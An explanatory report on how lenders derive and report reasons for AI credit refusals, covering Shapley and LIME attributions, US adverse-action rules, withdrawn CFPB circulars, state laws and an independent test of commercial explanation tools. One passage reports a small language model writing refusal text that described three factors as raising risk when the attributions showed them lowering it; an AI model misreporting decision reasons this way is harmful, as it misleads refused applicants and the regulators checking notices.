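# Standardised reporting of the factors behind AI decisions, and the limits of proprietary explanation tools

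## What it takes to report and check the reasons for an AI decision

Banks, insurers, online platforms and public authorities use computer models to make decisions about people, or to advise the staff who do. A lender's model takes facts about an applicant, such as income and the number of late payments, and estimates the chance that the applicant will fail to repay. Each fact is called a factor, or a feature in engineering. Traditional credit scorecards assign points for each factor and add them up, so anyone with the points table can see how a score was reached. Many newer models combine hundreds of decision trees (branching sequences of yes-or-no tests), and nobody can read the reasons for a result directly from such a model.

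A firm that has to give reasons for an AI decision can use an inherently interpretable model, which is simple enough that its own calculation serves as the explanation. Or it can keep a complex model and apply a separate method to the result, which produces a post-hoc explanation. *Accurate Ensembles, Fragile Narratives* (Pratama and Tseng, 2026) reports that post-hoc methods have become close to a default in credit risk management. The stated reasons then come from the explanation method and may not match what the credit model does. Researchers call the closeness of that match fidelity, or faithfulness.

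### From the application to the refusal

Suppose a loan applicant has high debt and a late payment on file. The lender gathers her data from the application form and from a credit bureau, a company that stores repayment histories. If an entry is wrong, even an accurate explanation of the resulting score will repeat the error. Such errors may be common. COMPAS, a proprietary tool used in the US justice system to estimate the chance of a new arrest, uses more than 130 factors. In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, Rudin (2018) calculated that a typing-error rate of 1% would put at least one mistake into more than half of the questionnaires. If the errors are independent, the share is about 73%.

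Engineers then convert the entries into the form the model takes, for example by replacing an exact age with an age band. *When Feature Representation Changes Local Explanations* (Patel, 2026) tests how this affects explanations. Patel trained a model on US census data to predict whether a person earns more than $50,000, froze it, and explained its predictions for the same 120 people before and after replacing each age with the midpoint of a band. The predicted class changed for 0.8% to 5.8% of them, depending on the bands. For 45% to 94%, the class stayed the same but SHAP, a widely used explanation method, assigned a markedly different influence to age. The order of the factors hardly changed. A notice listing only the leading factors would therefore have stayed mostly the same, but a record of the size of each influence would have changed. The experiment covers only one model, and it concerns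 income rather than credit.

Next, the model turns the prepared data into a number. *Explaining Adverse Actions in Credit Decisions Using Shapley Decomposition* (Nair, Feng and colleagues, 2022), written from inside the bank Wells Fargo, describes the usual arrangement. The lender chooses a threshold τ and approves an application x if the predicted default probability p(x) is at or below τ. If τ is 10% and the model predicts 20% for this applicant, the lender refuses her. The paper adds that the real process is usually more complex, and that a loan officer may make the decision with the model as a guide. In that case, an explanation of the score covers only part of the refusal, and anything else the loan officer considered needs a separate explanation.

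### Dividing the gap among the factors

An attribution is the amount by which one factor moved a particular output up or down. The lender measures it against a baseline, which is a reference case or group. Suppose the baseline is an applicant with low debt and no late payment, for whom the model predicts a 5% risk of default. The model predicts 20% for the refused applicant, which leaves a gap of 15 percentage points to explain. The lender can also run the model on two invented cases. It predicts 9% for an applicant with high debt but no late payment, and 11% for one with a late payment but low debt.

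Shapley values are one way to divide the 15 points. The mathematician Lloyd Shapley devised them in 1953 to share the gains of a joint effort among its participants. The calculation starts at the baseline, switches one factor at a time to the applicant's value and measures how much the output changes. Because the order of switching affects the result, the calculation averages each factor's effect over every possible order.

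| Order of switching | Points for debt | Points for the late payment |
|---|---|---|
| Debt first | 4 (from 5% to 9%) | 11 (from 9% to 20%) |
| Late payment first | 9 (from 11% to 20%) | 6 (from 5% to 11%) |
| Average | 6.5 | 8.5 |

Debt receives 6.5 points and the late payment 8.5, and together they make up the 15. SHAP, which Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, introduced, is a family of attribution methods that applies this idea to any model. For M factors, the attribution of factor i is

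φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! (M − |S| − 1)! / M! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

where the sum runs over every set S of the other factors, and v(S) is the model's output when the factors in S have the applicant's values and the rest stand at the baseline. The fraction is the share of all orders in which exactly the factors in S come before i. With two factors it is always one half, which gives the averages in the table.

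How the increase in risk is divided between the two factors is partly a convention. Debt alone adds 4 points and a late payment alone adds 6. The remaining 5 of the 15 points arise only when both are present, and the model's four outputs don't determine how to divide them. Reporting each factor's effect on its own (4 and 6) would leave those 5 points out. Reporting how far the risk would fall if each factor went away (9 for debt, 11 for the late payment) would count them twice. The Shapley method splits them equally. A lender could instead share them in proportion to the separate effects, which gives totals of 6 and 9 and also adds up correctly.

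Lundberg and Lee defend this choice with a theorem. They require that the attributions and the baseline output add up to the model's output, that an absent factor receive zero, and that a factor's attribution not fall if the model changes so that the factor contributes at least as much as before, whatever the other factors are. Among methods that explain an output as a sum of such numbers, only Shapley values meet all three requirements. The proportional split violates the third. A lender can cite the theorem as a principled reason for the equal split, but a person who cares more about something else, such as which error to correct, has no particular reason to want these properties.

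The size of the joint effect also depends on the scale. Nair and colleagues prefer log-odds, the logarithm of p/(1 − p), because lenders usually fit their models on that scale, though they note that the method also works with probabilities. Converting the four predictions to log-odds gives a gap of 1.56 units, of which the combination accounts for only 0.07. That is less than a twentieth of the gap, compared with a third when it is measured in percentage points. The final division barely changes in this example, with debt accounting for about 43% of the gap on either scale, but a statement such as "the combination of the two counted heavily against you" would be true only in percentage points.

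The choice of baseline, meaning what an applicant is compared with, can change which factor appears to be the main reason for a refusal. Sudjianto and Burakov (2026), in *Conditional Weight of Evidence for Gradient-Boosted Credit Models*, simulated an applicant with a recent serious delinquency who was using 53% of her available credit. When they compared her with a broad sample of applicants who had narrowly passed, the delinquency contributed most to the gap. When they compared her with passing applicants whose delinquency histories were more like hers, and who used 27% of their credit on average, her credit use contributed most. Lenders can choose among several baselines, including a strong profile, a typical one and the nearest point at which the applicant would have passed. Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026), in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*,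 argue for a baseline close to the approval line because a refusal notice has to show where the application fell short of qualifying.

The number of model runs required doubles with each added factor, from four for two factors to eight for three and more than a million for twenty. Practical tools therefore rely on estimates, many of which assume that the factors are independent of one another. A tool that assumes this may combine a large balance with a small credit limit and a low rate of credit use, although the rate is the balance divided by the limit. Sudjianto and Burakov treat the three as one block because changing one without the others produces a record that no applicant could have.

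### Other kinds of explanation

LIME, introduced by Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin in *Why Should I Trust You?* (2016), also produces attributions. It creates many altered versions of the application, runs the model on each, and fits a simple formula to the results, giving more weight to versions close to the original. The weights in that formula are the explanation. Ribeiro and colleagues acknowledge that where the model is highly non-linear even close to the case, no simple formula may describe it faithfully. Nair and colleagues rule LIME out for refusals in which the refused applicant and the approved reference lie far apart, because a formula fitted around one point is a poor guide to a distant one. LIME's results also vary by chance. When Patel repeated the explanations with nothing else altered, they were 2.5 to 4.6 times less consistent than SHAP's at the settings used.

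Explanation methods often disagree about the same prediction. Of 25 practitioners interviewed for *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* (2022), 21 said they often ran into this. On a public set of 32,581 loan applications, Pratama and Tseng found that SHAP and LIME shared eight of their ten most important factors but ranked them quite differently, with a rank correlation of 0.43. Rankings can also change with the model. *SHAP Stability in Credit Risk Management* (2025), a study of credit-card defaults in Taiwan, found that rankings were stable for the strongest and weakest factors but unstable for those in between. A refusal notice usually has room for only a few reasons, so the ranking determines which ones the applicant is given.

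A counterfactual explanation states which change in the inputs would have changed the result, without measuring how much each input contributed. Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017), in *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*, give the example of an applicant who was refused a loan on an income of £30,000 but would have received it on £45,000. They want explanations to help people understand a decision, contest it, or obtain a different one in future, and they argue that none of this requires knowing the model's internal logic.

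For the applicant at 20%, the counterfactual depends on the threshold. Without the late payment, her risk would be 9%, under the 10% limit, and the lender would approve the loan. Without the high debt, it would be 11%, and the lender would still refuse. Debt accounts for 6.5 of the 15 points, yet paying it off would not get her the loan, and she cannot undo the late payment. Wachter and colleagues recognise this problem and suggest offering several counterfactuals, chosen with regard to what the person can change. This is sensible, but it also lets the firm choose among several true statements, some of which are easier to contest than others.

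Rudin would avoid these problems by giving up complex models for high-stakes decisions. She argues that a post-hoc explanation cannot have perfect fidelity, because an explanation that matched the model everywhere would be the model, and the firm could use it instead. An explanation that agrees with the model 90% of the time is wrong in 10% of cases, and the recipient cannot tell which ones. This objection applies most directly to methods like LIME that build a stand-in for the model. Exact Shapley values are calculated correctly from the model's own outputs, but they compress those outputs. A reader who adds the 6.5 points for debt to the 5% baseline would expect a risk of 11.5% for high debt alone, when the model gives 9%.

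Researchers disagree about how much accuracy a lender would lose by switching to an interpretable model. Rudin holds that with well-prepared tabular data the difference is often insignificant, and reports that three simple rules based on age and past crimes predict rearrest as accurately as COMPAS. Pratama and Tseng write that in credit, complex models outperform logistic regression (a simple weighted formula) by enough that institutions are unwilling to give up the advantage. A model of an interpretable type can also be too large to read, such as a decision tree with thousands of branches.

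### From numbers to a sentence

The lender now has to turn attributions into something the applicant can read, and the usual first step is to keep only the largest. Shanklin and colleagues show that this can leave out the factors whose correction would change the result most. For example, a short credit history and heavy use of credit might raise the log-odds of default by 4 together but have no effect separately, while delinquency adds 3 and recent credit inquiries add 2.5, each on its own. The Shapley method gives the two combined factors 2 each, so a notice with room for two reasons lists delinquency and inquiries. Yet correcting either of the combined factors would lower the log-odds by 4, more than correcting either factor on the notice. If the bureau had misreported the applicant's use of credit, the notice would give her no reason to check it.

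Ranking factors by the effect of removing them can overlook factors that contributed to a decision. If a penalty applies when either of two factors is bad, and both are, removing one leaves the penalty in place, so neither factor appears to matter. Tests of an explanation's fidelity are ambiguous in a similar way. One common test keeps only the listed factors and checks whether the prediction stays the same, while another deletes them and checks whether it changes. If heavy credit use matters only in combination with a short credit history, a notice that lists only the heavy use does well on the second test and badly on the first. Shanklin and colleagues conclude that the term "faithful" leaves such choices open, and that whoever evaluates an explanation has to justify them from the purpose the explanation serves.

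The next step is to word the reasons. India's central bank requires lenders to give the main reasons for a refusal in writing, and *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) asks what a bank using several hundred decision trees can put in the letter. It could give the factor that a local approximation ranked highest, the change that would have reversed the decision, or a sentence that a loan officer writes afterwards. US lenders often choose from a list of standard phrases. Some developers now have a language model write the text from the attributions.

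Pratama and Tseng built a system of this last kind and checked its output. They gave a small language model, with 2.7 billion parameters, the four leading factors and the direction of each, and instructed it to explain how those factors changed the risk. In one case they audited, the text described three factors as raising the applicant's risk, although the attributions showed them lowering it. One case is not enough to estimate an error rate, and far larger models are now available. They recommend comparing the finished sentence with the attributions before it is sent, a check that does not depend on the model's size.

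### One decision and the whole system

Firms and authorities also publish documents about their systems in general, rather than about individual decisions. A model card briefly describes a model's purpose, training data, measured performance and known limits. A public register lists the automated systems that a body uses and their purposes. The guidance *What goes into an explanation?* from Britain's Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the data protection regulator, distinguishes process-based explanations, which show that an organisation designed and ran its system responsibly, from outcome-based explanations, which set out what happened in a particular decision.

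System documentation cannot replace the reasons for an individual decision. A register entry might correctly state that payment history is an important factor, but it would not show how many points a late payment added for a particular applicant. In the loan example, a late payment adds 6 points for someone with low debt and 11 for someone with high debt. Ribeiro and colleagues point out that a factor can matter across a whole model but not in a given case, and vice versa. Even the best model card would not show that the bureau had attached someone else's late payment to an applicant's file.

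A single refusal letter doesn't show how often the model errs or whether one group is refused more often than others.

### Who reads the reasons, and what they can see

The affected person typically receives the result and perhaps some reasons. She can spot a wrong entry because she knows her own circumstances, but she has no means of testing the model. The deployer, meaning the firm or authority that uses the system to decide, may be little more able to test it if it bought the system from a provider. The ICO advises such buyers to question the vendor, since they will need to understand the system to explain it. A regulator's access depends on its legal powers, while an independent auditor's access depends on a contract or a statute. Providers may resist both by claiming a trade secret, meaning information that is valuable because it is secret.

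With access to outputs alone, a refused applicant who has one result can verify very little, but an auditor who may submit test applications can verify much more. The auditor could obtain the 5%, 9%, 11% and 20% in four queries and recompute the attributions of 6.5 and 8.5 without seeing the model, provided that the lender discloses its baseline and method. With a realistic number of factors, the auditor would have to sample combinations of them, and would also need some assurance that the model being queried is the one that made the decision.

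Someone who receives only the explanation can confirm that 5, 6.5 and 8.5 add up to 20, and can compare the letters sent to similar applicants. But the total would still be 20 if the lender had replaced 6.5 and 8.5 with invented figures of 10 and 5.

If the lender has kept the inputs and the model version it used for a decision, an auditor with access to the model can rerun that decision, try other baselines and see which factors the calculation uses. The auditor still has to be careful with explanation tools. Patel cites work by Slack and colleagues showing that a developer can make SHAP and LIME produce harmless-looking explanations for a biased model, by exploiting the unrealistic combinations of values that both tools feed into it.

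### Three questions

The same three questions apply to all laws, databases and commercial tools that deal with the reasons for automated decisions.

1. What does the firm or authority have to report, and in what form?
2. Can an outsider check it?
3. What shows that the firm understands the tool that produced the explanation?

An applicant needs the reasons in a plain sentence, while a regulator who wants to compare a million refusals needs them as codes or numbers in fixed fields. Checking the reasons depends on access to the AI system and on whether the firm discloses how it produced its figures, including the baseline, the scale, the grouping of related factors and the rule for selecting reasons.

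The third question arises because a firm can buy an explanation tool and forward its output without knowing what the numbers mean. The ICO's *Build your system to ensure you are able to extract relevant information* includes a checklist that indicates what evidence to look for. Under this checklist, organisations should confirm that a tool suits their application, tell staff and affected people that it gives an incomplete picture of the model, record each update and its effect on results, and make clear who is responsible for validating explanations. A ticked box is weak evidence by itself. Test results are better, such as the spread of attributions over repeated runs, or the tool's performance on a model for which the firm already knows the true reasons behind decisions.

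## Credit refusals in the United States: a list of standard reasons

US lenders had to give reasons for refusing credit long before they used machine learning. In 1976, Congress added this duty to the Equal Credit Opportunity Act (ECOA), which bans discrimination in lending. It expected the duty to discourage discrimination and to show applicants what to improve or which mistake to correct. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), a federal regulator, sets out the Act's detailed rules in Regulation B and issues an official commentary on them. A separate statute, the Fair Credit Reporting Act (FCRA), applies when a decision draws on data from a credit bureau.

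### What the applicant receives

A lender has 30 days from receiving a complete application to notify the applicant of its decision. If it refuses, it must send a notice of adverse action that either gives specific reasons or explains how to obtain them. The duty also applies when a lender closes an existing account, worsens its terms or declines to raise a credit limit. Under Regulation B, the reasons must be the principal ones, and a lender can't just write that the applicant fell short of its internal standards or failed to reach a qualifying score.

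The CFPB's official commentary, *Comment for 1002.9*, sets no fixed number of reasons but advises that more than four are unlikely to help the applicant, so four serves as an informal limit. The reasons must accurately describe factors that the lender actually considered or scored. A lender must include a principal reason, such as the age of the applicant's car, even if it looks odd. The lender can state a factor such as "length of residence" without explaining how or why it counted against the applicant.

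The commentary also covers decisions that combine a scoring model with a loan officer's review. If the applicant fails at the scoring stage, the reasons must come from the score. If she passes that stage and the officter then refuses her, they must come from the officer's review. If her score falls in a grey band and the officer refuses her after a review, the notice must give reasons from both the score and the review.

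The FCRA adds a disclosure about the credit score itself, and the two duties are easy to confuse.

| | ECOA and Regulation B | FCRA |
|---|---|---|
| What the reasons explain | The refusal or other adverse action | The credit score used in the decision |
| Who must give them | Lenders | Anyone who acts on a credit bureau's report, including landlords, employers and insurers |
| How many | No fixed number; more than four unlikely to help | Up to four key factors, or five if the number of inquiries is one of them |
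| Order | None prescribed | By effect on the score |

A lender that lists only the key factors behind the credit score has not met its ECOA duty. The score may be only one factor in the lender's model, alongside income or the size of the loan, and the lender may have refused the application for another reason. According to a summary by the compliance site RegAlert, the FCRA notice must also tell the applicant which bureau supplied the data and that she can get a free copy of her report. The free copy may be more useful than the reasons to an applicant who suspects a wrong entry.

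### From the model to the reason codes

To prepare the notice, a lender with a scoring model first identifies the factors that lowered the applicant's score, either by comparing her points with a baseline or by computing attributions. It then translates those factors into reason codes, the short standard phrases that appear on the notice. Appendix C of the CFPB's Regulation B contains ten sample forms, some with a checklist of common reasons and a space for others. Lenders have an incentive to stay close to the checklist because proper use of the forms counts as compliance.

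Translating a model's factors into reason codes loses information, and how much depends on choices the applicant never sees. Suppose a model uses 300 factors and scores a refused applicant 60 points below the baseline. Her utilisation, the share of her available credit that she is using, accounts for 8 of those points. Five factors that describe late payments over different periods account for 3 points each. Utilisation comes first if the lender ranks single factors, but late payments come first, with 15 points, if it adds up the factors that share a code before ranking. The two codes together account for 23 of the 60 points. Two more codes worth 5 points each would fill the notice and still leave 27 points, almost half the gap, unexplained.

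Adding measures together can also hide a factor completely. If one measure of recent credit inquiries lowers the applicant's score by 6 points and another raises it by 5, the code for inquiries has a net effect of 1 point and is left off the notice. An error in the first measure would then go undetected. The commentary doesn't specify whether lenders should group measures before ranking them. Its rule that the notice must include every principal reason works well for a scorecard with ten lines, but when a model has 300 factors that each contribute a little, the lender has to decide what "principal" means.

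Even a well-chosen code omits the size of the effect and the value the lender had on file. It may also omit the direction, as when a notice lists "number of accounts", which could mean too many or too few. There is no obvious code for a combination of factors, such as high debt together with a late payment.

### One refusal, two main reasons

Under the commentary, a lender may choose the reasons by comparing the applicant's points for each factor with the average for all applicants, or with the average for applicants whose total was at or slightly above the pass mark. The lender may also use any other method that produces results substantially similar to either.

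These comparisons can point to different reasons. In an invented example, a lender's scorecard has three factors and a pass mark of 110, and the lender refuses an applicant who scores 75.

| Factor | Applicant | All applicants (average) | Shortfall | Just above the pass mark (average) | Shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Credit history | 20 | 45 | 25 | 30 | 10 |
| Utilisation | 25 | 40 | 15 | 45 | 20 |
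| Inquiries | 30 | 35 | 5 | 40 | 10 |
| Total | 75 | 120 | 45 | 115 | 40 |

Her main problem is credit history if the lender compares her with all applicants, but utilisation if it compares her with those who narrowly passed. Both answers are arithmetically correct and lawful, and the notice need not disclose which comparison the lender made. With only three factors, a lender could list them all, and the choice of baseline would affect only their order. On a longer scorecard, it would also affect which reasons appear.

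The choice matters because an applicant who reads "credit history" may conclude that she can only wait, while one who reads "utilisation" may pay down a card and apply again. She would not learn from either phrase that she was 35 points short, or that fixing one factor would not be enough. Raising her history points to the all-applicant average would bring her score only to 100, and raising her utilisation points to the level of those who narrowly passed would bring it only to 95.

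Shanklin and colleagues argue for a baseline near the approval line, which favours the second comparison, but the commentary lets the lender choose either. It also describes both comparisons in terms of points per factor, which a scorecard has and a model made of hundreds of decision trees does not. A lender with such a model can use attributions instead of points, but it is then unclear what the results should be "substantially similar" to, so the lender has to construct the point of comparison as well as the explanation.

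### What became of the CFPB's circulars

In *Adverse action notification requirements in connection with credit decisions* (2022), a circular to enforcement agencies, the CFPB took the position that lenders have the same duty to give reasons whatever technology they use. A lender may not use a complex algorithm if that prevents it from giving specific and accurate reasons, and failing to understand its own methods is no defence.

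In an endnote on post-hoc explanations, the CFPB wrote that lenders must still be able to validate the accuracy of these methods because they only approximate the model, and that this may be impossible for less interpretable models. This requirement bears directly on whether a firm understands its explanation tool, but the CFPB didn't specify a test or say how accurate an approximation has to be.

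A second circular, the CFPB's *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2023-03* (2023), bars lenders from ticking the nearest box on the sample form if it doesn't describe the factor they used. If a model refuses someone because of her profession, "insufficient projected income" would probably not be an acceptable reason, even if the lender believes that the profession predicts income. If a lender cuts a credit limit because of where a customer shops, "purchasing history" would probably be too vague, and the lender would likely have to name the type of shop or goods. The CFPB argued that such detail matters most when nobody would expect the factor, since the lender doesn't have to explain how the factor affected its decision.

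The CFPB withdrew both circulars on 12 May 2025, in a notice in the Federal Register (2025) that covered dozens of guidance documents. It gave three reasons: it would now issue guidance only where this was necessary and reduced compliance burdens, it was cutting back its own enforcement, and firms had no strong claim to rely on non-binding guidance. It did not specifically criticise either circular. It described the withdrawal as "not necessarily final", but *CFPB Guidance Tracker Rescinded & Remaining*, a list the law firm Morgan Lewis updated in April 2026, still shows both as withdrawn.

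However, a later trade column, *CFPB Issues AI Underwriting Guidance On Adverse Action Notices* (Liput, 2026), describes a "Circular 2026-03" of 5 May 2026 with much the same content as the 2022 circular. The CFPB's *Recent updates* page lists no such document, though it may not list circulars at all. The number may be a mistake for 2022-03, and a lender would be unwise to rely on the column.

The withdrawal had limited effect because the circulars were policy statements that mostly restated binding rules. The CFPB amended Regulation B in 2026, with effect from 21 July. Cooley's *CFPB Finalizes Significant Changes to Regulation B*, a law firm's summary, lists three changes, none of them to the notice rules. The commentary in force after that date still requires accurate reasons that reflect the factors actually scored, and Appendix C still bars lenders from ticking the closest listed reason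 in place of the actual one. The withdrawal removed only the CFPB's worked examples and the endnote on validation. A lender that has never tested its attributions would still struggle to prove that its reasons are accurate, but the notice rules do not expressly require testing.

State attorneys general and the federal bank regulators can still enforce the law, as the withdrawal notice points out. The National Consumer Law Center, an advocacy group, argues that lawyers can keep using the withdrawn interpretations in consumer litigation (NCLC, 2025). A court may find the reasoning persuasive but need not follow it.

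One of the 2026 amendments does affect what people can do with the reasons. The CFPB removed liability for disparate impact, meaning harm to a protected group from a rule that looks neutral. National Law Review's *CFPB Final Rule Revises ECOA Framework, Narrows Disparate Impact and Discouragement Standards* reports that a neutral factor now breaches the regulation only if it is a proxy that somebody designed or applied with the intention of favouring or disadvantaging a group. Someone who collected many notices might find that one factor weighs mainly on one group, but could not tell from them whether anyone intended it. Ballard Spahr's *Mortgage Banking Update* (2026), a law firm's newsletter, reports that a legal challenge to the amendments was still pending in August 2026 and that Illinois has enacted its own disparate impact standard for credit decisions.

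### State rules for 2027

California, Colorado and Connecticut have passed rules on automated decisions that extend well beyond credit. These rules require an account of how a system was involved in a decision but don't prescribe a list of reason codes.

California's rules apply from January 2027 to firms that use automated systems for significant decisions, including lending. A person can ask how the system processed her data and what the outcome was, and the firm must explain the logic in plain language. The firm may withhold trade secrets and information that would help people commit fraud. The rules cover only systems that replace or substantially replace human judgement, so they don't cover a decision by a loan officer who understands the system's output, weighs other information and has the authority to overrule the system.

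Connecticut amended its privacy law in 2025, and the changes took effect in July 2026. After an automated decision with serious effects, a person can question the result, learn the reason for it and review the data behind it, but only where feasible. The law also protects trade secrets when someone asks for access to their data.

Colorado's statute, SB 26-189, mainly requires firms to tell people that a system played a part in a decision, describe that part after an unfavourable outcome, and let people correct wrong data and ask for human review. By September 2026 the state had published draft regulations, Ballard Spahr reported, so it was not yet settled how much detail firms would have to provide.

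These laws may add little for someone refused a loan. The privacy statutes of California and Connecticut exempt personal data that federal financial privacy law already governs, which includes most of what a bank holds about a loan applicant. The applicant's main source of reasons will still be the federal notice. People refused a tenancy or a job have more to gain from the state rules, because ECOA doesn't entitle them to reasons and the FCRA entitles them at most to an explanation of a credit score.

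### Who can check a notice

If a notice lists recent inquiries and the applicant's bureau report shows none, either the data or the explanation is wrong, but even if the report shows them, she cannot tell whether they were among the main reasons for the refusal. European law gives people a right to ask for more information, but ECOA gives her no right to see the points, the baseline or the model.

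Collecting many notices wouldn't show whether the stated reasons were the ones that mattered most in a lender's model. If one bank cites credit history far more often than another, its model may put more weight on history, or the bank may compare applicants with a different group or categorise its factors differently before ranking them. The notices would look the same in all three cases. Someone reading them could spot a vague or plainly impossible reason, or a lender that sends everyone the same four codes, but not a plausible reason that ranked ninth in the model.

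The lender's supervisor can still ask to see the model. The examination procedures that the CFPB updated in July 2026 still include a module on risks from models, according to National Law Review's *CFPB Updates ECOA Baseline Review Procedures*. In its performance report for 2025, the CFPB describes checks on adverse action notices as part of its work on banks that refuse or drop customers for improper reasons. These checks cover only the lenders that examiners choose to visit, and the CFPB has announced that it is reducing enforcement to what statutes require.

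Even then, an examiner can reproduce a notice only from what the lender has kept. Regulation B requires lenders to keep consumer applications, the information they used to evaluate them and the notices for 25 months. It doesn't expressly mention the model version, the attributions or the rules for assigning codes. If a lender hasn't kept these, even a supervisor with full legal powers may be unable to tell whether an old notice was accurate.

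Much therefore depends on the lender's own tests, particularly if it bought its explanation tool, since commercial tools vary in accuracy. It could recompute the reasons for a sample of past refusals with both baselines in the commentary and count how often the four reasons change. It could also correct the factors named in a notice, rerun the model and see whether the score rises as much as the attributions imply. For a scorecard, it could print the points on the notice: "utilisation: you scored 25; applicants who narrowly passed averaged 45". The applicant still couldn't verify the 45, but she would know which comparison the lender had made and how far short she fell.

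## An independent test of seven companies' explanation tools

A lender that buys an explanation tool may have little more than the seller's word that the tool's reasons match the credit model. FinRegLab, a US non-profit that researches financial technology, tested such tools with researchers from Stanford's business school. They gave seven companies the same credit models and asked them to explain the same decisions. The companies were Arthur, H2O.ai, Fiddler, RelationalAI, SolasAI, Stratyfy and Zest AI. *Machine Learning Explainability & Fairness* (Blattner, Stark and colleagues, 2023) updates the results first published in 2022. The researchers knew of no other public, independent evaluation of commercial tools in the context of US lending rules.

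The study also covers discrimination and the stability of models over time. Six of the seven companies took part in the work on refusal notices. Five of them explained refusals, and the sixth only suggested ways for applicants to gain approval. For comparison, the researchers added four versions of free, open-source tools.

### One set of models and 3,000 refusals

The data came from one of the three national US credit bureaus and covered 2009 to 2017. The researchers selected people who had applied for a credit card between November 2011 and May 2012, and trained models to predict a serious delinquency, a write-off or a bankruptcy within 24 months of opening the card. Each record had 652 factors, such as balances, credit limits, inquiries and late payments over various periods. Many of them overlapped.

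Four baseline models used these data. A logistic regression and a small neural network used only 44 of the factors, and the study calls them simple. A larger neural network and a model built with XGBoost, a popular program for combining decision trees, used all 652, and the study calls them complex. The XGBoost model ranked a random defaulter as riskier than a random non-defaulter 87% of the time, compared with 82% for the logistic regression. Four companies also supplied models of their own.

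The researchers set the approval limit at a 10% predicted risk of default and drew 3,000 applicants whom the XGBoost model would have refused. For each applicant and each model, they asked for the four factors that contributed most to the refusal, because a notice typically lists four.

The test produced nine sets of answers, five from companies and four from the open-source tools. Four sets ranked the factors by signed SHAP values, listing those that raised the predicted risk most. Two ranked them by absolute SHAP values, which measure the size of the influence in either direction. The other three used LIME, and two of those also ignored the sign. When a ranking ignores the sign, a refusal notice based on it can list a factor that lowered the applicant's predicted risk as a reason for refusal.

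| Factor | Attribution (points of default risk) | Place in signed ranking | Place in absolute ranking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mortgage payment history | −7 | not listed | 1 |
| Late card payments | +6 | 1 | 2 |
| Use of available credit | +5 | 2 | 3 |
| Card balances | −4 | not listed | 4 |
| Recent inquiries | +3 | 3 | not listed |
| Age of accounts | +2 | 4 | not listed |

The absolute ranking lists her good mortgage record as the main reason for refusing her. Reason codes often omit the direction of an effect, so the loan officer would see "mortgage payment history" as an ordinary reason. The applicant might think the bureau had recorded her payments wrongly.

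### Two tests of fidelity

Nobody knew the true reasons for the complex models' decisions, so the researchers compared the tools' answers with benchmarks instead of marking them right or wrong.

The nearest-neighbour test looked for another applicant with almost the same values on the four listed factors and checked whether the model refused that person too. If the model approved many of these neighbours, something outside the list must have mattered. The perturbation test changed the four listed factors in the applicant's favour, reran the model and measured how far the predicted risk fell. It repeated this with four random factors and with the four factors most closely correlated with the listed ones. The correlated factors are the hardest comparison to beat, because a tool can easily pick a near-duplicate of the factor that matters.

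| Source of the four factors | Neighbours approved, complex models | Neighbours approved, logistic regression | Change in predicted risk, complex models | Change in predicted risk, logistic regression |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Signed SHAP (four sets) | 4% | 9% | −4 points | −7 points |
| LIME (three sets) | 28% | 18% | +1 point | −12 points |
| Random choice | 33% | 27% | 0 points | +1 point |

On the complex models, all four signed SHAP sets beat both the random and the correlated factors. The LIME sets beat random factors only 56% of the time in the perturbation test, and changing the LIME factors slightly raised the predicted risk on average. The risk could rise because the main version of the test changed a factor even when the only possible change was for the worse, but a version without such changes gave similar results. The two absolute SHAP sets fell in between, with 15% to 24% of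 neighbours approved.

The tools ranked differently on the logistic regression, where changing the factors that LIME picked lowered the predicted risk by 12 points, compared with 7 for signed SHAP. A logistic regression is already close to the kind of simple formula that LIME fits. For refusals, these figures don't support the claim in the study's introduction that low-fidelity tools are weak on simple models too.

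The averages are weaker evidence against LIME than they appear, because two of its three sets also ignored the sign. Still, even the best LIME set had 20% of neighbours approved on the complex models, compared with 6% for the worst signed SHAP set. The study covered only nine sets, so it is better evidence about these implementations than about SHAP and LIME in general.

Blattner and colleagues found that the commercial tools did no better or worse overall than the open-source ones. The choice of method mattered more than the finer settings within it. A lender therefore can't assume that a paid product is more accurate than free software, though the price may cover other things, such as support or monitoring.

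Even the best lists explained only part of a refusal. An applicant at 20% whose score fell by 4 points would still be at 16%, well over the 10% limit. Changing all four factors brought an average of 13% of applicants under the limit for signed SHAP and 15% for the best set. Many applicants started far above the limit, and in a model with hundreds of factors, each one usually has little effect.

Changing the factors listed in the companies' explanations of their own models moved the predicted risk by 6 to 10 points and brought 11% to 38% of applicants under the limit. Those models differ from the baselines, and the study reports no random benchmark for them, so the larger changes don't prove that the explanations were better. For three of the five models with results, the first two factors on the list had more effect than the last two only about half the time, so an applicant would have learned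 almost nothing from the order of the reasons on a notice based on those lists.

### Good tools that disagree

The researchers measured consistency by counting how many of the four factors two tools shared for the same applicant and model. On average, pairs of signed SHAP tools shared 2.4 factors on the logistic regression and 1.8 on the complex models. Pairs of LIME tools shared 1.1 and 0.3, respectively. So two tools can both pass the fidelity tests and still disagree on more than half of the factors they list for the same applicant.

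Some of this disagreement is harmless. One tool may pick mortgage payments 30 days late and another those 60 days late, but both would become the same reason code. When the researchers sorted the factors into 14 broader categories, such as credit use and severe delinquency, agreement between signed SHAP tools on the complex models rose from 1.8 to 2.25. That is close to the figure for the logistic regression without grouping.

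The 14 categories removed only about a fifth of the disagreement between good tools, measured by the number of factors that don't match, yet the study's introduction reports that grouping and correlation resolve most of it. Using just four categories, based on the type of loan, removed much more. But with so few categories a high score means little, because two lists that both include "credit card" may still refer to different problems.

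Two tools can make the same mistake, so high consistency doesn't prove accuracy either. The researchers treat consistency as useful only among tools that have already done well on fidelity.

Explanations from the same kind of tool also varied between models. For the same applicants, signed SHAP lists for the XGBoost model and the large neural network overlapped by only 30%, although the two models predicted default almost equally well. Two models can reach similar scores by relying on different factors, so the low overlap needn't be a fault in the tool. A lender that replaces its model therefore has to test its explanations again, even if the new model refuses much the same people.

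### Reasons and routes to approval

In a separate task, the researchers asked the companies for a small set of changes, ideally no more than four, that would get each refused applicant approved within a year. They told the companies which factors could change in that time, in which direction, and how much those factors usually changed. Current law doesn't require lenders to suggest such changes.

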